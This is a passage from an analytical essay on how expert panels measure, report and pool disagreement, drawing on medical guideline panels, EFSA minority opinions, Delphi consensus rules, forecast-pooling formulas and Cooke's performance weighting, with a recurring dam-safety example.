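Fortune (2025) took the CIA's "low confidence" to suggest that the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". The US Preventive Services Task Force, an influential panel of volunteer experts that advises on screening and other preventive care for people without symptoms, has a formal category that combines much the same conditions. It grades a service A, B, C or D when it can judge the balance of benefits and harms, and issues an "I statement" when it cannot because the evidence is lacking, of poor quality or conflicting.

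This definition refers to conflict between studies, and a Task Force could agree unanimously that the studies conflict. A doctor therefore can't tell from an I statement whether the members disagreed. Some other medical panels, such as those that use the RAND/UCLA method to judge when a treatment is appropriate, check their members' ratings for disagreement.

In January 2022 the Task Force issued an I statement on screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It applied to people aged 50 or over who had no symptoms or diagnosis of the condition and had never had a stroke. A doctor who saw only the letter might have thought that little research existed. In fact the evidence was quite different at each step from the test to the benefit:

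- **Detection:** trials had shown that screening with heart monitors finds more cases than ordinary care.
- **Treatment:** in people with an established diagnosis, older trials had shown that the blood thinner warfarin prevents many strokes, though such drugs also cause bleeding.
- **Cases found by screening:** these are often brief episodes without symptoms, and researchers did not know whether treating them would prevent as many strokes.

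Two large trials had tested screening for atrial fibrillation more directly. In STROKESTOP, Swedish researchers invited about half of a group of 75- and 76-year-olds to screening and followed everyone for roughly seven years. About half of those invited took part. The rate of a combined outcome that included strokes, deaths and serious bleeding was about 4% lower in the invited group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In the Danish LOOP trial, doctors implanted heart monitors in older people at raised risk of stroke. The monitors detected far more atrial fibrillation, and the rate of stroke or related clots was about 20% lower, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no benefit.

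The two trials measured different outcomes, and both results are compatible with a modest benefit, so they are poorly described as conflicting just because only one was significant. The most important gap in the evidence concerned the risk to people whose condition only screening would find. A trial in people with brief, silent episodes might fill that gap, but more trials of warfarin in patients diagnosed in the ordinary way would not.

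The Task Force explains its reasoning in the full text of each recommendation, much as IPCC authors do in their chapters. But the letter is the same whether nobody has studied a service or several good trials have tested it and found opposite results. A patient might sensibly wait for research in the first case, while in the second her doctor could ask which trials enrolled people like her.

### Minority opinions in European food safety

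The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food risks for the European Union. Its scientific panels decide by majority. The EU's General Food Law of 2002, which created EFSA, requires it to publish the panels' opinions immediately after adoption, "minority opinions always being included". A member who loses the vote can therefore explain her reasons to the same readers as the majority.

In 2010 an EFSA panel reviewed bisphenol A, a chemical then common in plastics and the linings of food cans. The existing limit for safe daily intake was 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Some new animal studies had reported effects at lower doses, but the panel found them too weak to justify changing the limit. One member wrote a minority opinion. She agreed that the studies could not support a lower limit, but thought they raised enough doubt for EFSA to call the existing limit temporary.

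She gave the same number as the majority but disputed how settled it was, and a count of the panel's votes for or against 50 micrograms would not have shown that disagreement. Regulators could keep using the limit while knowing that one expert thought it might need revision. EFSA did set a temporary limit of 4 micrograms in 2015, and in 2023 it cut the limit by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms. These later decisions used newer studies and methods, so they don't prove that the majority was wrong in 2010, but they do suggest that the minority opinion was worth printing.

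The food law treats disagreement between institutions separately. When EFSA and another EU or national scientific body differ over a substantial issue, they must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document that identifies the points in dispute. This happened with the 2023 limit, which the European Medicines Agency and Germany's risk assessment institute did not accept. These critics could not have filed a minority opinion because they did not sit on EFSA's panel.

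### Whether authority requires a joint answer

Many panels publish no dissent at all. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, Beatty (2006) studied a group of geneticists, commissioned by the US National Academy of Sciences, who had to decide on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Their 1956 report presented a consensus. Beatty describes how concerns about credibility and authority affected the group as it weighed presenting agreement against reporting its differences accurately. Deciding what dose was acceptable was also partly a question of values, which expertise in genetics could not settle.

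*Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post about the paper, quotes two of the reasons Beatty considers for hiding disagreement. One is the paternalistic idea that the public may be better off if experts speak with one voice, as children supposedly are when their parents do. The other is that experts protect their status by keeping their quarrels private. A group of experts can hide disagreement through "joint acceptance", in which they let a position stand as the group's even though some of them don't personally hold it.

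A better argument for a joint answer than either of these is that a minister who receives two rival estimates must choose between them, usually knowing less than the people in either camp, and may pick the one that suits her. Advocates can do the same in public. Hart's newsletter begins with a "scoreboard" of the agencies that favour a laboratory origin and mentions the four agencies and the NIC on the other side only near the end. In 2021, a supporter of the natural explanation could have been just as selective by citing the count without mentioning that the one opposing agency had the higher confidence.

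Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, reply that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and a minority that the others cannot dismiss improves that deliberation. A demand for unanimity harms both the discussion and its transparency, because a panel that must agree has a motive to press the last holdout to give in, or to weaken the wording until everyone can sign. If the public later learns of the split, it may also doubt the findings on which the members did agree.

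Beatty and Moore want panels to keep taking joint positions. They propose "deliberative acceptance", in which joint acceptance is partly about the conclusion and partly about the procedure. A member can let a conclusion stand as the panel's because she accepts how the panel reached it, even if she would have answered differently. EFSA's 2010 opinion comes close to this, since the panel gave regulators one limit and published the member's objection. Under the proposal, someone still has to decide which minorities the others may dismiss, and a majority has an interest in that decision.

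It is harder to apply to panel B, because neither of its numbers has majority support. Members of such a panel can still agree on what divides them. Outside reviewers of the 2021 COVID-19 assessment advised the NIC to emphasise points of agreement, and the published version opens with several, including that the virus was not a biological weapon. If Dellsén is right that experts' disagreement on one issue can support trust in their agreement on others, the split over the virus's origin should make those findings more credible. The agencies also agreed that they could give a firmer answer if they had evidence of the specific route by which an animal first infected a person, or evidence that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak.

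## Measuring disagreement and deciding when it is large enough to report

A panel that reports disagreement as a separate verdict needs a measure of how far apart its members are and a cut-off above which it says they disagree. Medical panels have developed detailed rules for this, because they may rate hundreds of treatment decisions and cannot write a page of explanation for each. Economists have studied the related question of whether the spread of experts' forecasts also shows how uncertain those experts are.

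### Interquartile range and percentage agreement

The interquartile range is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. Percentage agreement is the share of members whose answers fall in one band of the scale, such as the top third. Suppose ten engineers rate a plan to rebuild the dam's spillway from 1 (a very bad idea) to 9 (a very good one). The table shows both measures for five possible results. Each quartile is the middle answer of the lower or upper half.

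| Ratings | Interquartile range | Share rating 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Five 1s, five 9s | 8 | 50% |
| Five 6s, five 7s | 1 | 50% |
| Five 3s, five 7s | 4 | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 | 30% |
| Two 1s, eight 9s | 0 | 80% |

The interquartile range does not show the shape of the distribution of answers. It is 4 both for a panel with one camp at 3 and another at 7 and for a panel scattered over the whole scale. The chair can look for the premise that divides the two camps, but the scattered panel may have no such premise.

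Percentage agreement doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are. If five engineers rate the plan 1 and five rate it 9, half support it, and they are as divided as ten people can be on this scale. If five rate it 6 and five rate it 7, half still support it because the cutoff for support falls between those ratings, even though the engineers nearly agree.

Neither measure is much use when eight engineers say 9 and two say 1. The interquartile range is zero, and 80% agreement is enough for most panels to declare a consensus. The dam's owner would not learn that two of her ten engineers think the plan is a serious mistake.

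### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted the Delphi method to judge when a medical procedure is appropriate. Panel members read a review of the research and rate a long list of "indications", each describing a type of patient who might have the procedure. Ratings run from 1, where the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. The panel then meets, sees how the group rated each indication, discusses the differences and rates the list again.

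The method removes some of the disagreement that arises when members read a question differently. Members have to ignore cost and imagine an average patient with an average doctor. At the meeting, the moderator has a sheet marking the indications with widely spread ratings, and can ask whether members were thinking of different patients. If they were, the panel can split the indication in two and rate each part.

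After the second round, each indication goes into one of three classes:

- **Appropriate:** the median is 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Inappropriate:** the median is 1 to 3, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** the median is 4 to 6, or the panel disagrees, whatever its median.

On a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three members rate the indication 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. Agreement means that no more than two members fall outside the three-point band (1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9) that contains the median. Some sets of ratings meet neither definition. If four members rate the indication 5 and five rate it 8, for example, the level of agreement is "indeterminate", but the procedure still counts as appropriate.

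RAND's researchers tried other definitions before choosing this one. The most sensitive counted a panel as disagreeing if it had at least one rating of 1 to 3 and at least one of 7 to 9, so one dissenter could move an indication into the uncertain class. Under the rule they adopted, one or two dissenters on a panel of nine can't do that. The researchers had to judge how large a minority should affect the verdict, because they couldn't determine that from statistics alone.

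The rule is also awkward for panels of other sizes. For a panel to count as divided, a group of European projects required three members at each end of the scale on panels of eight to ten, four on panels of eleven to thirteen, and five on panels of fourteen to sixteen. Three members are 37.5% of a panel of eight but only 30% of a panel of ten, so a panel of ten can more easily count as divided.

### A limit that depends on symmetry

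Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid developed a measure that works for a panel of any size. It uses the interpercentile range, here the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. They noticed that when ratings were symmetrical around 5, the middle of the scale, a fairly small range was enough to match RAND's definition of disagreement. When ratings leaned towards one end, it took a larger range. They therefore made the limit rise with the distance between 5 and the midpoint of the two percentiles:

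Limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the midpoint from 5)

The panel disagrees if its interpercentile range is larger than this limit. Suppose twelve doctors give the ratings 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8.

1. The 30th percentile is 2.3 and the 70th is 6, so the range is 3.7.
2. The midpoint of 2.3 and 6 is 4.15, which is 0.85 from the middle of the scale.
3. The limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.85, or about 3.63.
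4. The range of 3.7 is above the limit, so the panel disagrees.

The older rule would miss this split. On a panel of twelve, it requires four members at each end of the scale, and only two doctors gave a rating of 7 or more. But a clear gap separates the six who gave 3 or less from the six who gave 6 or more.

The two rules can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the ratings are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7 and 8. Four doctors are in the top band and eight in the bottom one, so under the older rule the panel disagrees and the procedure is classed as uncertain. Under the newer measure, the range is 3.5, which is below the limit of about 3.78, so the panel doesn't disagree. Because its median is 3, the procedure is classed as inappropriate. The measure's developers found this more sensible, since two-thirds of the panel are at the low end. But a third of the doctors thought the benefits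 outweighed the harms, and a patient who saw only the class would not know that.

A small change in the ratings can also change the verdict. *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method* describes a statement that 28 people rated. The median was 2, which would normally mean that the panel rejected it. But the 30th percentile was 2 and the 70th was 6, so the range was 4. This exceeded the limit of 3.85, and the result was "no consensus". If the 70th percentile had been 5, the range would have been 3 and the limit 4.6, and the panel would have rejected the statement.

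The Madrid researchers chose 2.35 and 1.5 because these values best reproduced RAND's earlier rule. They compared the two rules on more than 6,500 real sets of ratings and over 16,400 theoretical ones, and found very few differences. This shows that a continuous formula can replace the older rule, but because the researchers fitted the formula to that rule, the match is not independent evidence that either rule uses the right threshold for disagreement.

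### Middling ratings and split ratings

A panel's median rating for a procedure is 5 if all nine members rate it 5, and also if four rate it 1, one rates it 5 and four rate it 9. Both procedures are "uncertain". A doctor might let the patient's preferences decide if all nine members think that the benefits and harms roughly balance. But when the panel is split, four experts think the procedure would do the patient much more harm than good, and the doctor needs to know why. Panel members may also choose 5 because they have too little evidence to choose anything else.

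The twelve doctors in the worked example had a median rating of 4.5, so the procedure would be classed as uncertain whether or not they disagreed. The disagreement calculation would therefore change what a reader sees only if the report printed its result next to the class. The moderator's sheet shows both, with one symbol for the class and another for the level of agreement, but a published list of classes would leave out the level of agreement.

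Researchers who borrow the method handle this in different ways. *Definition of Consensus*, an appendix to a Delphi study, classifies both a score of 4 to 6 and a failure to reach consensus as "uncertain". It uses "disagreement" for scores of 1 to 3 to mean that the panel disagrees with the statement, so the label applies even when all the members give the same low score.

*Modified RAND-UCLA classification criteria*, a table from another study, separates a panel's verdict from its level of agreement. The median determines whether the panel approves a statement, rejects it or is uncertain, while a separate scale runs from "high consensus" to "no consensus". Readers can thus tell a split panel from one whose members gave middling ratings. But "high consensus" requires all votes to fall in 1 to 3 or all in 7 to 9, and nine votes of 5 would not fit any level on the scale. The scale should also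 cover agreement that a question is finely balanced.

### How Delphi studies define consensus

Most Delphi studies in health use simpler rules. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 studies from 2018 to April 2021 and found that 81% defined consensus as percentage agreement. The cut-offs ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. About a fifth of the studies used a mean or median as a criterion, though a panel split between ratings of 1 and 9 can have the same average as a panel whose members all chose 5. In 12% of the studies, they could not tell which points on the scale counted as agreement.

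These were some of the better-reported studies. Schifano and Niederberger excluded 194 others because it was unclear whether they were Delphi studies or how they determined consensus. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. About 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. In 86 of the 100 studies, the researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those 86 had set a threshold in advance.

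A researcher who sees the ratings before setting the cut-off for consensus can choose one that produces the answer she wants. If 14 of 20 panel members support a recommendation, they have reached consensus at a cut-off of 70% but not at 75%, and both cut-offs are common. The CREDES checklist for conducting Delphi studies, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, therefore calls for researchers to set the criterion in advance and plan what to do if the panel doesn't meet it. This prevents them from fitting the cut-off to the result, but the cut-off may still be arbitrary. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* presents a more recent reporting guideline, developed through a Delphi study that itself used a conventional cut-off of 75%.

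The rating scale also affects how easily a panel reaches a given percentage of agreement. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which Lange and colleagues used a 75% cut-off with scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because different numbers of points counted as agreement. Panel members with similar backgrounds also tend to agree on more items than a mixed group does.

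Feedback during the study may then push agreement towards the cut-off. The same review describes research by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view when they saw that agreement was already above 75%. Some may have found the majority's reasons persuasive, while others may have wanted to finish the questionnaire. The final percentage does not show how many moved for each reason.

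A label for agreement can mislead readers even when the rule behind it is clear. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* calls agreement of 51 to 60% "weak consensus", 61 to 94% "moderate" and 95% or more "strong". A panel split 51 to 49 would therefore count as having reached weak consensus. The paper states its definition openly, but someone who sees only the label may think the panel leaned slightly in one direction when it could have been split almost evenly.

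The cut-off would matter less if reports printed how many members gave each rating. Readers could then apply a stricter or looser rule themselves, and the cut-off would decide only the headline. The cut-off could also depend on how the report will be used. The dam's owner would probably want to hear about two engineers in ten who expect a collapse, even if that means some false alarms. A medical school that wants advice on its curriculum can more safely accept 80% agreement.

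### Separating disagreement from each expert's uncertainty

All these measures describe the distance between members' answers, but none takes into account how sure each member is. When members give probabilities, the chair can measure both with the variance, which is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. If she averages the members' probability distributions into one, the variance of the combined distribution has two parts:

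Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

To see why, take an expert whose distribution has mean *m* and variance *v*, and let *M* be the average of all the experts' means. For any outcome *x*, the distance from *M* is (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *M*). Its square is (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *M*) + (*m* − *M*)². Under this expert's distribution, the first term averages *v*. The middle term averages zero because *x* averages *m*, and the last term does not depend on *x*. The expert's average squared distance from *M* is therefore *v* + (*m* − *M*)². Averaging this over all the experts gives the two parts of the formula.

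If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a forecast that gives a yes/no event a probability *p* has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). On panel A, all ten engineers say 50%, so each forecast has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance between their means is zero. On panel B, half say 5% and half say 95%, so each forecast has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Each mean is 0.45 from the panel average of 0.5, so the variance between the means adds 0.45² = 0.2025.

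| Ten engineers' probabilities of failure | Average own variance | Variance of means | Total | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% (panel A) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Five say 5%, five say 95% (panel B) | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 | 81% |
| Nine say 5%, one says 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0729 | 0.1204 | 61% |
| Five say 48%, five say 52% | 0.2496 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| Five say 0.1%, five say 1% | 0.00545 | 0.00002 | 0.00547 | 0.4% |

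Panels A and B have the same total because, for a yes/no event, the total depends only on the average probability. The difference between the panels appears only when the total is divided into its parts. The formula also counts a lone dissenter, whom the interquartile range leaves out, and attributes almost none of the total to the difference between 48% and 52%.

Measuring disagreement by its share of the variance works badly for rare disasters. If half the engineers on a panel give a dam a 1% chance of failing and half give it 0.1%, the first group thinks failure is ten times as likely, and the owner might spend a lot of money because of that difference. Yet disagreement accounts for only 0.4% of the variance, because the two probabilities are close in absolute terms. For questions like this, a panel would do better to report the ratio between its members' estimates.

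An expert's own variance also doesn't measure how confident the expert is, since it is 0.25 both for the statisticians with the fair coin and for engineers who say 50% because they know nothing about the dam. The calculation does not apply to panel C, whose members declined to give a single probability.

### Disagreement and uncertainty in economic forecasts

Forecasters of a quantity such as inflation can report how uncertain they are as well as give a single forecast. Two economists may both expect inflation of 2%, while one thinks it will almost certainly fall between 1.5% and 2.5% and the other would not be surprised by 0% or 4%. Some long-running surveys collect each forecaster's probability distribution as well as a single forecast, so economists can check whether disagreement rises and falls with uncertainty. Many had used disagreement as a substitute for measured uncertainty because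 single forecasts are easier to obtain.

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) made this comparison using predictions of inflation and national output from a quarterly survey of American forecasters. They defined consensus as the degree of agreement among the forecasters' single-value forecasts, and measured uncertainty by the width of each forecaster's probability distribution. The spread of the single-value forecasts tended to understate the uncertainty the forecasters reported. Bomberger (1996) found some support for using disagreement as a measure of inflation uncertainty.

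Lahiri and Sheng (2010) offered an explanation for the gap between disagreement and uncertainty. They divided each forecaster's error into a part specific to that forecaster and a part that all forecasters share, caused by future shocks to the whole economy. In their model, uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance that forecasters expect from those common shocks. At the end of 2019, for instance, economists broadly agreed that the American economy would grow modestly in 2020, but the pandemic made nearly all of their forecasts wrong.

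Using data from the same American survey, Lahiri and Sheng found that disagreement was a reasonable substitute for uncertainty when the economy was stable, but not when it was volatile. Disagreement is also a less reliable substitute in longer-range forecasts, which leave more time for common shocks, so a panel's agreement about the distant future is weaker evidence that uncertainty is low.

Even when a survey does collect distributions, averaging them can mislead. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) applies the variance formula to the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, but calculates every other statistic from each person's distribution separately. Suppose two forecasters both think that inflation is more likely to be far above their central estimate than far below it. If the one with the lower estimate is also less certain, their averaged distribution can show the opposite.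 A central bank that looked only at the average would then worry about unusually low inflation, even though both forecasters considered unusually high inflation the greater risk.

Disagreement can fall as uncertainty rises. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) reports a strong negative correlation between the two, using consumers' expectations to measure disagreement. In the paper's model, people have different, imperfect information about the economy. Disagreement rises when their information becomes more varied but falls when shocks to the economy itself become larger, even though larger shocks make the future harder to predict. In a deep recession, for example, most people may expect bad times without knowing how bad they will be. This correlation among consumers may not hold for a panel of experts who have exchanged reasons, but it is a reason not to treat a narrow spread as a sign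 of knowledge.

Dalkey's students answered almanac questions, and their errors grew with the spread of their answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. But almanac questions have fixed answers, so no later shock could make all the students wrong together. Such a shock can happen after a forecast, so a forecasting panel cannot take a narrow spread as reassurance.

Agreement can also be misleading when forecasters' information is old. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who observe a changing quantity at different times. As everyone's information gets older, their forecasts all move towards the long-run average, so they agree more while each becomes less certain.

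Suppose the water behind the dam tends to return to its normal level, with half of any difference disappearing each month. One engineer read the gauge a month ago and another read it two months ago, and both found the water 8 metres above normal. They now expect it to be 4 metres and 2 metres above normal, so they differ by 2 metres. If their readings were five and six months old instead, they would expect it to be 25 and 12.5 centimetres above normal, and would differ by only 12.5 centimetres. They would agree more closely even though they knew less about the current water level. The chair could find out why by asking when each of them last read the gauge.

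## Whether to combine conflicting forecasts into one number

Even when a panel's chair knows how far apart its members are, she still has to decide whether to publish a single pooled forecast. Many forecasters think she always should, because decision-makers need a number and a pooled forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's. Others think she shouldn't average the answers of experts who disagree about how the world works. American nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when one expert's answers strongly affected the estimated earthquake hazard at dozens of power plants.

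### Pooling formulas

Suppose that *n* members give the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*. The chair can combine them into one probability *P* in several ways:

- **Linear pool:** the average of the probabilities, *P* = (*p*₁ + … + *pₙ*) / *n*.
- **Median:** the middle probability, or the midpoint of the middle two if *n* is even.
- **Logarithmic pool:** the average of the log odds, converted back into a probability. The odds for a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) is the average of the members' log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

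If nine engineers say 5% and one says 95%, the linear pool is 14% and the median is 5%. The logarithmic pool averages the natural logarithms of the odds, which are −2.944 for 5% (odds of 1 to 19) and +2.944 for 95% (odds of 19 to 1). The average is (9 × −2.944 + 2.944) / 10, or about −2.36, which converts back to a probability of 8.7%.

For panel B, with five members at 5% and five at 95%, all of these methods give 50%. They differ most when one member is far from the rest or when the probabilities are very small, and the choice of method can determine whether a result falls above or below a threshold. A single high answer raises the linear pool a lot. The logarithmic pool is more sensitive to extreme certainty, because one answer of exactly 0% brings it down to 0%, unless another member answers exactly 100%, which makes it undefined.

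### The case for always pooling

The argument for always publishing a pooled forecast has three premises:

1. A decision needs a probability.
2. The panel is the best available source of one.
3. Pooled forecasts are, on average, more accurate than those of the individual members.

If all of these are true and the chair publishes only the split, the dam's owner has to work out a number herself, and she will probably do it worse than the panel would have.

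An analyst most clearly needs a probability when the panel's answer feeds into a larger calculation. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on predicting how long patients will live, points out that such calculations often need a single distribution for each input. Analysing each expert's answers separately can produce too many scenarios for a decision-maker to use. For example, if ten experts each give an answer for three inputs, there are 1,000 possible combinations.

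But some decisions don't need a single probability. If the owner can prevent a collapse by spending 2% of what it would cost her, the repair is worth making at any probability above 2%, so both camps on panel B would recommend it. If the repair costs 30% of the loss, the camps give opposite advice, and whatever she does, she acts as though the probability were above or below 30%. She then needs a judgment about the probability, but it can be her own instead of a pooled forecast. She might read both camps' reasons, find one account of the dam more convincing and give it more weight than a headcount would.

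### Who is on the panel

The panel's members know far more about dams than the owner does. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, write that experts can help when statistical models perform poorly because data are sparse or conditions are changing quickly. This is a good reason to consult a panel, but it doesn't follow that the average of its answers is the best probability to use.

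The average also depends on whom the owner invited. Panel B's 50% comes from having five members in each camp. If she had invited seven engineers who say 5% and three who say 95%, the linear pool would be 32%, the logarithmic pool 24% and the median 5%, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the dam. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, points out more generally that the share of experts who hold a view does not tell us how likely the view is to be correct. Seven engineers may agree because they all studied under the same professor.

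*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that combining forecasts from highly correlated sources is unlikely to improve accuracy, so independent advice is especially valuable.

### How much accuracy pooling adds

Researchers often score a yes/no forecast by its squared error. If *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a forecast of *p* scores (*p* − *x*)², and a lower score is better. For the linear pool, the algebra that separates disagreement from each expert's own uncertainty also gives this result:

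Pool's score = members' average score − variance of members' probabilities

The variance of the members' forecasts can't be negative, so the linear pool never scores worse than its members on average. The pool gains most when its members disagree most, which looks like a strong argument for pooling a divided panel.

On panel B, the camp that turns out to be closer scores 0.05² = 0.0025 and the other scores 0.95² = 0.9025, so the members' average score is 0.4525. Subtracting the variance of 0.2025 gives the pool a score of 0.25, whether or not the dam fails. This is much better than the members' average, but someone who knew nothing about dams could match it by always answering 50%. The pool's error is also a hundred times the closer camp's. The formula guarantees that the owner does better on average with the pool than with a member she picks at random, but not that the pool contains useful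 knowledge.

Pooling can do more than this when members make different mistakes, because their errors partly cancel out over many questions. The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The team improved on the plain average by giving more weight to people with good records and moving the pooled probability further from 50%.

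That second adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that raises their forecast to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Every pool described above would also give 80%. But someone who had both clues would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or about 94%.

A panel that has already shared its evidence gains less from combining its forecasts. Its members no longer hold separate information, and averaging doesn't cancel the errors within a camp if they all come from the same mistaken premise. Evidence from forecasters who worked separately on hundreds of short-term questions is therefore a weaker guide to a panel that still disagrees after a long discussion.

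### Weighting experts by past performance

If some members are better forecasters than others, the chair can give them more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, developed a widely used way to do this called the classical model. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on it during a volcanic eruption that began in 1995. A typical version has four steps:

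1. Each expert answers calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the true answers or will soon learn them. For each quantity, the expert gives a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high.
2. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them.
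3. The analyst calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck. This is the expert's score for statistical accuracy.
4. The analyst multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. The resulting weights go into a linear pool of the experts' answers to the real questions.

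The accuracy score uses the statistic *r* = 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*), where *N* is the number of calibration questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell in each interval and *pᵢ* is the expected share. Suppose two engineers answer ten questions each. The first has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four intervals, so *r* is about 0.89. The second has 3, 2, 2 and 3, so *r* is about 15. The usual chi-square approximation, with three degrees of freedom, gives accuracy scores of about 0.83 and 0.002. The second engineer's ranges were much too narrow, and six of the ten true answers fell outside them.

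In 49 commissioned applications between 2006 and 2018, about 75% of the 530 experts would have failed this test at the conventional cut-off of 0.05, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. The applications included 580 calibration questions. An equal-weight pool therefore gives most of its weight to people who misjudge their own uncertainty.

The weights look good on the calibration questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe a review of 33 professional studies in which the reviewers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in most of the studies. *Expert Elicitation*, by Colson and Cooke, presents the classical model as a way to check experts' judgments before relying on them, which is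 useful whether or not the analyst then pools the answers.

For panel B, the method would help most if the calibration questions depended on the disputed premise. Questions about seepage in other dams built on the same clay might show that one camp understands the clay better, while questions about concrete or rainfall would only show which engineers are good at stating their uncertainty. Performance weights can also leave a dissenter with almost no influence on the forecast. If two engineers have accuracy scores of 0.83 and 0.002 and equal scores for informativeness, the first gets more than 99% of the weight, or all of it if the second falls below the cut-off. The pooled forecast is then practically one person's opinion, but a reader could mistake it for the opinion of two.

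### Experts with different causal models

Keith and Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, object to pooling for a more basic reason. An expert's forecast follows from a view of how the world works. If two experts hold incompatible views, at most one is right, and the average of their forecasts may not follow from any view that anyone holds. A plan based on the average may then be wrong whichever expert is right.

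Suppose the half of panel B that blames seepage expects the leak to double every year, while the half that thinks the clay is swelling expects it to halve every year. An analyst who averages the two growth factors, 2 and 0.5, gets 1.25, which would make the leak about nine times its present size after ten years. But the first group expects it to be more than 1,000 times its present size by then, and the second expects it to have almost stopped. Pumps sized for the averaged forecast would be far too small if the first group is right and unnecessary if the second group is right.

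The damage depends partly on what the analyst averages. If she works out each camp's forecast separately and then gives each a 50% chance, the combined distribution still has two peaks, so the owner can see that nobody expects a ninefold leak. The mistake comes from averaging the inputs or publishing only the mean outcome. But the 50% weights still come from a headcount, which is the problem Keith identified.

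In a 2014 paper on the use and abuse of expert judgment in public policy, Morgan discussed when it makes sense to combine experts' judgments. Where experts have very different views, he advised following the consequences of each view separately and finding out whether the difference matters to the decision. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on that paper, he also warned against treating experts' judgments as a cheap alternative to doing the science. A pooled number can encourage this mistake because it makes an open scientific question look settled enough to act on.

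*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, also suggests analysing how each expert's judgment affects the result instead of combining the judgments. Differences in how its experts valued the condition of a river ranged from slight to considerable. The paper says such differences may be useful because they can reveal schools of thought.

Separate analyses are enough to decide what to do only if they all recommend the same action. Otherwise, the owner still has to weigh one camp against the other. Keith and Morgan's objection therefore gives her a reason to look at the views behind the panel's average before accepting it, but no way to choose which view to act on.

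### Publishing both

A defender of pooling can reply that the chair can print both the pooled forecast and, next to it, the number of members who gave each answer. The owner of panel B's dam would read that the pooled forecast is 50%, with five members at 5% and five at 95%. This adds one line, and nobody could accuse the panel of hiding its disagreement.

Reporting disagreement separately doesn't settle which combined number to print. When nine panel members say 5% and one says 95%, the chair could defend 5% (the median), 8.7% (from the geometric mean of the odds) or 14% (the mean), and the number she prints first will influence what the owner thinks the panel found. The disagreement may also get lost when someone uses the report. An engineer modeling flood risk downstream needs one value, so he copies the combined number and leaves out the disagreement. Some analysts would rather pass on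 a set of probabilities, known as a credal set, but this only works if the model can use one.

If experts share a causal model and differ only in their estimates, say between 4% and 8%, a pooled forecast reported with the range is useful and unlikely to mislead. If their causal models conflict, the report should begin with each camp's forecast and reasons. Any pooled number should come afterward, with a label that identifies it as a calculation and gives the weights.

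### One expert and the hazard at American nuclear plants

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Analysts need to know where and how often earthquakes start, and how the shaking changes as it travels through the ground. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so experts have little data for the region and can reasonably interpret it differently.

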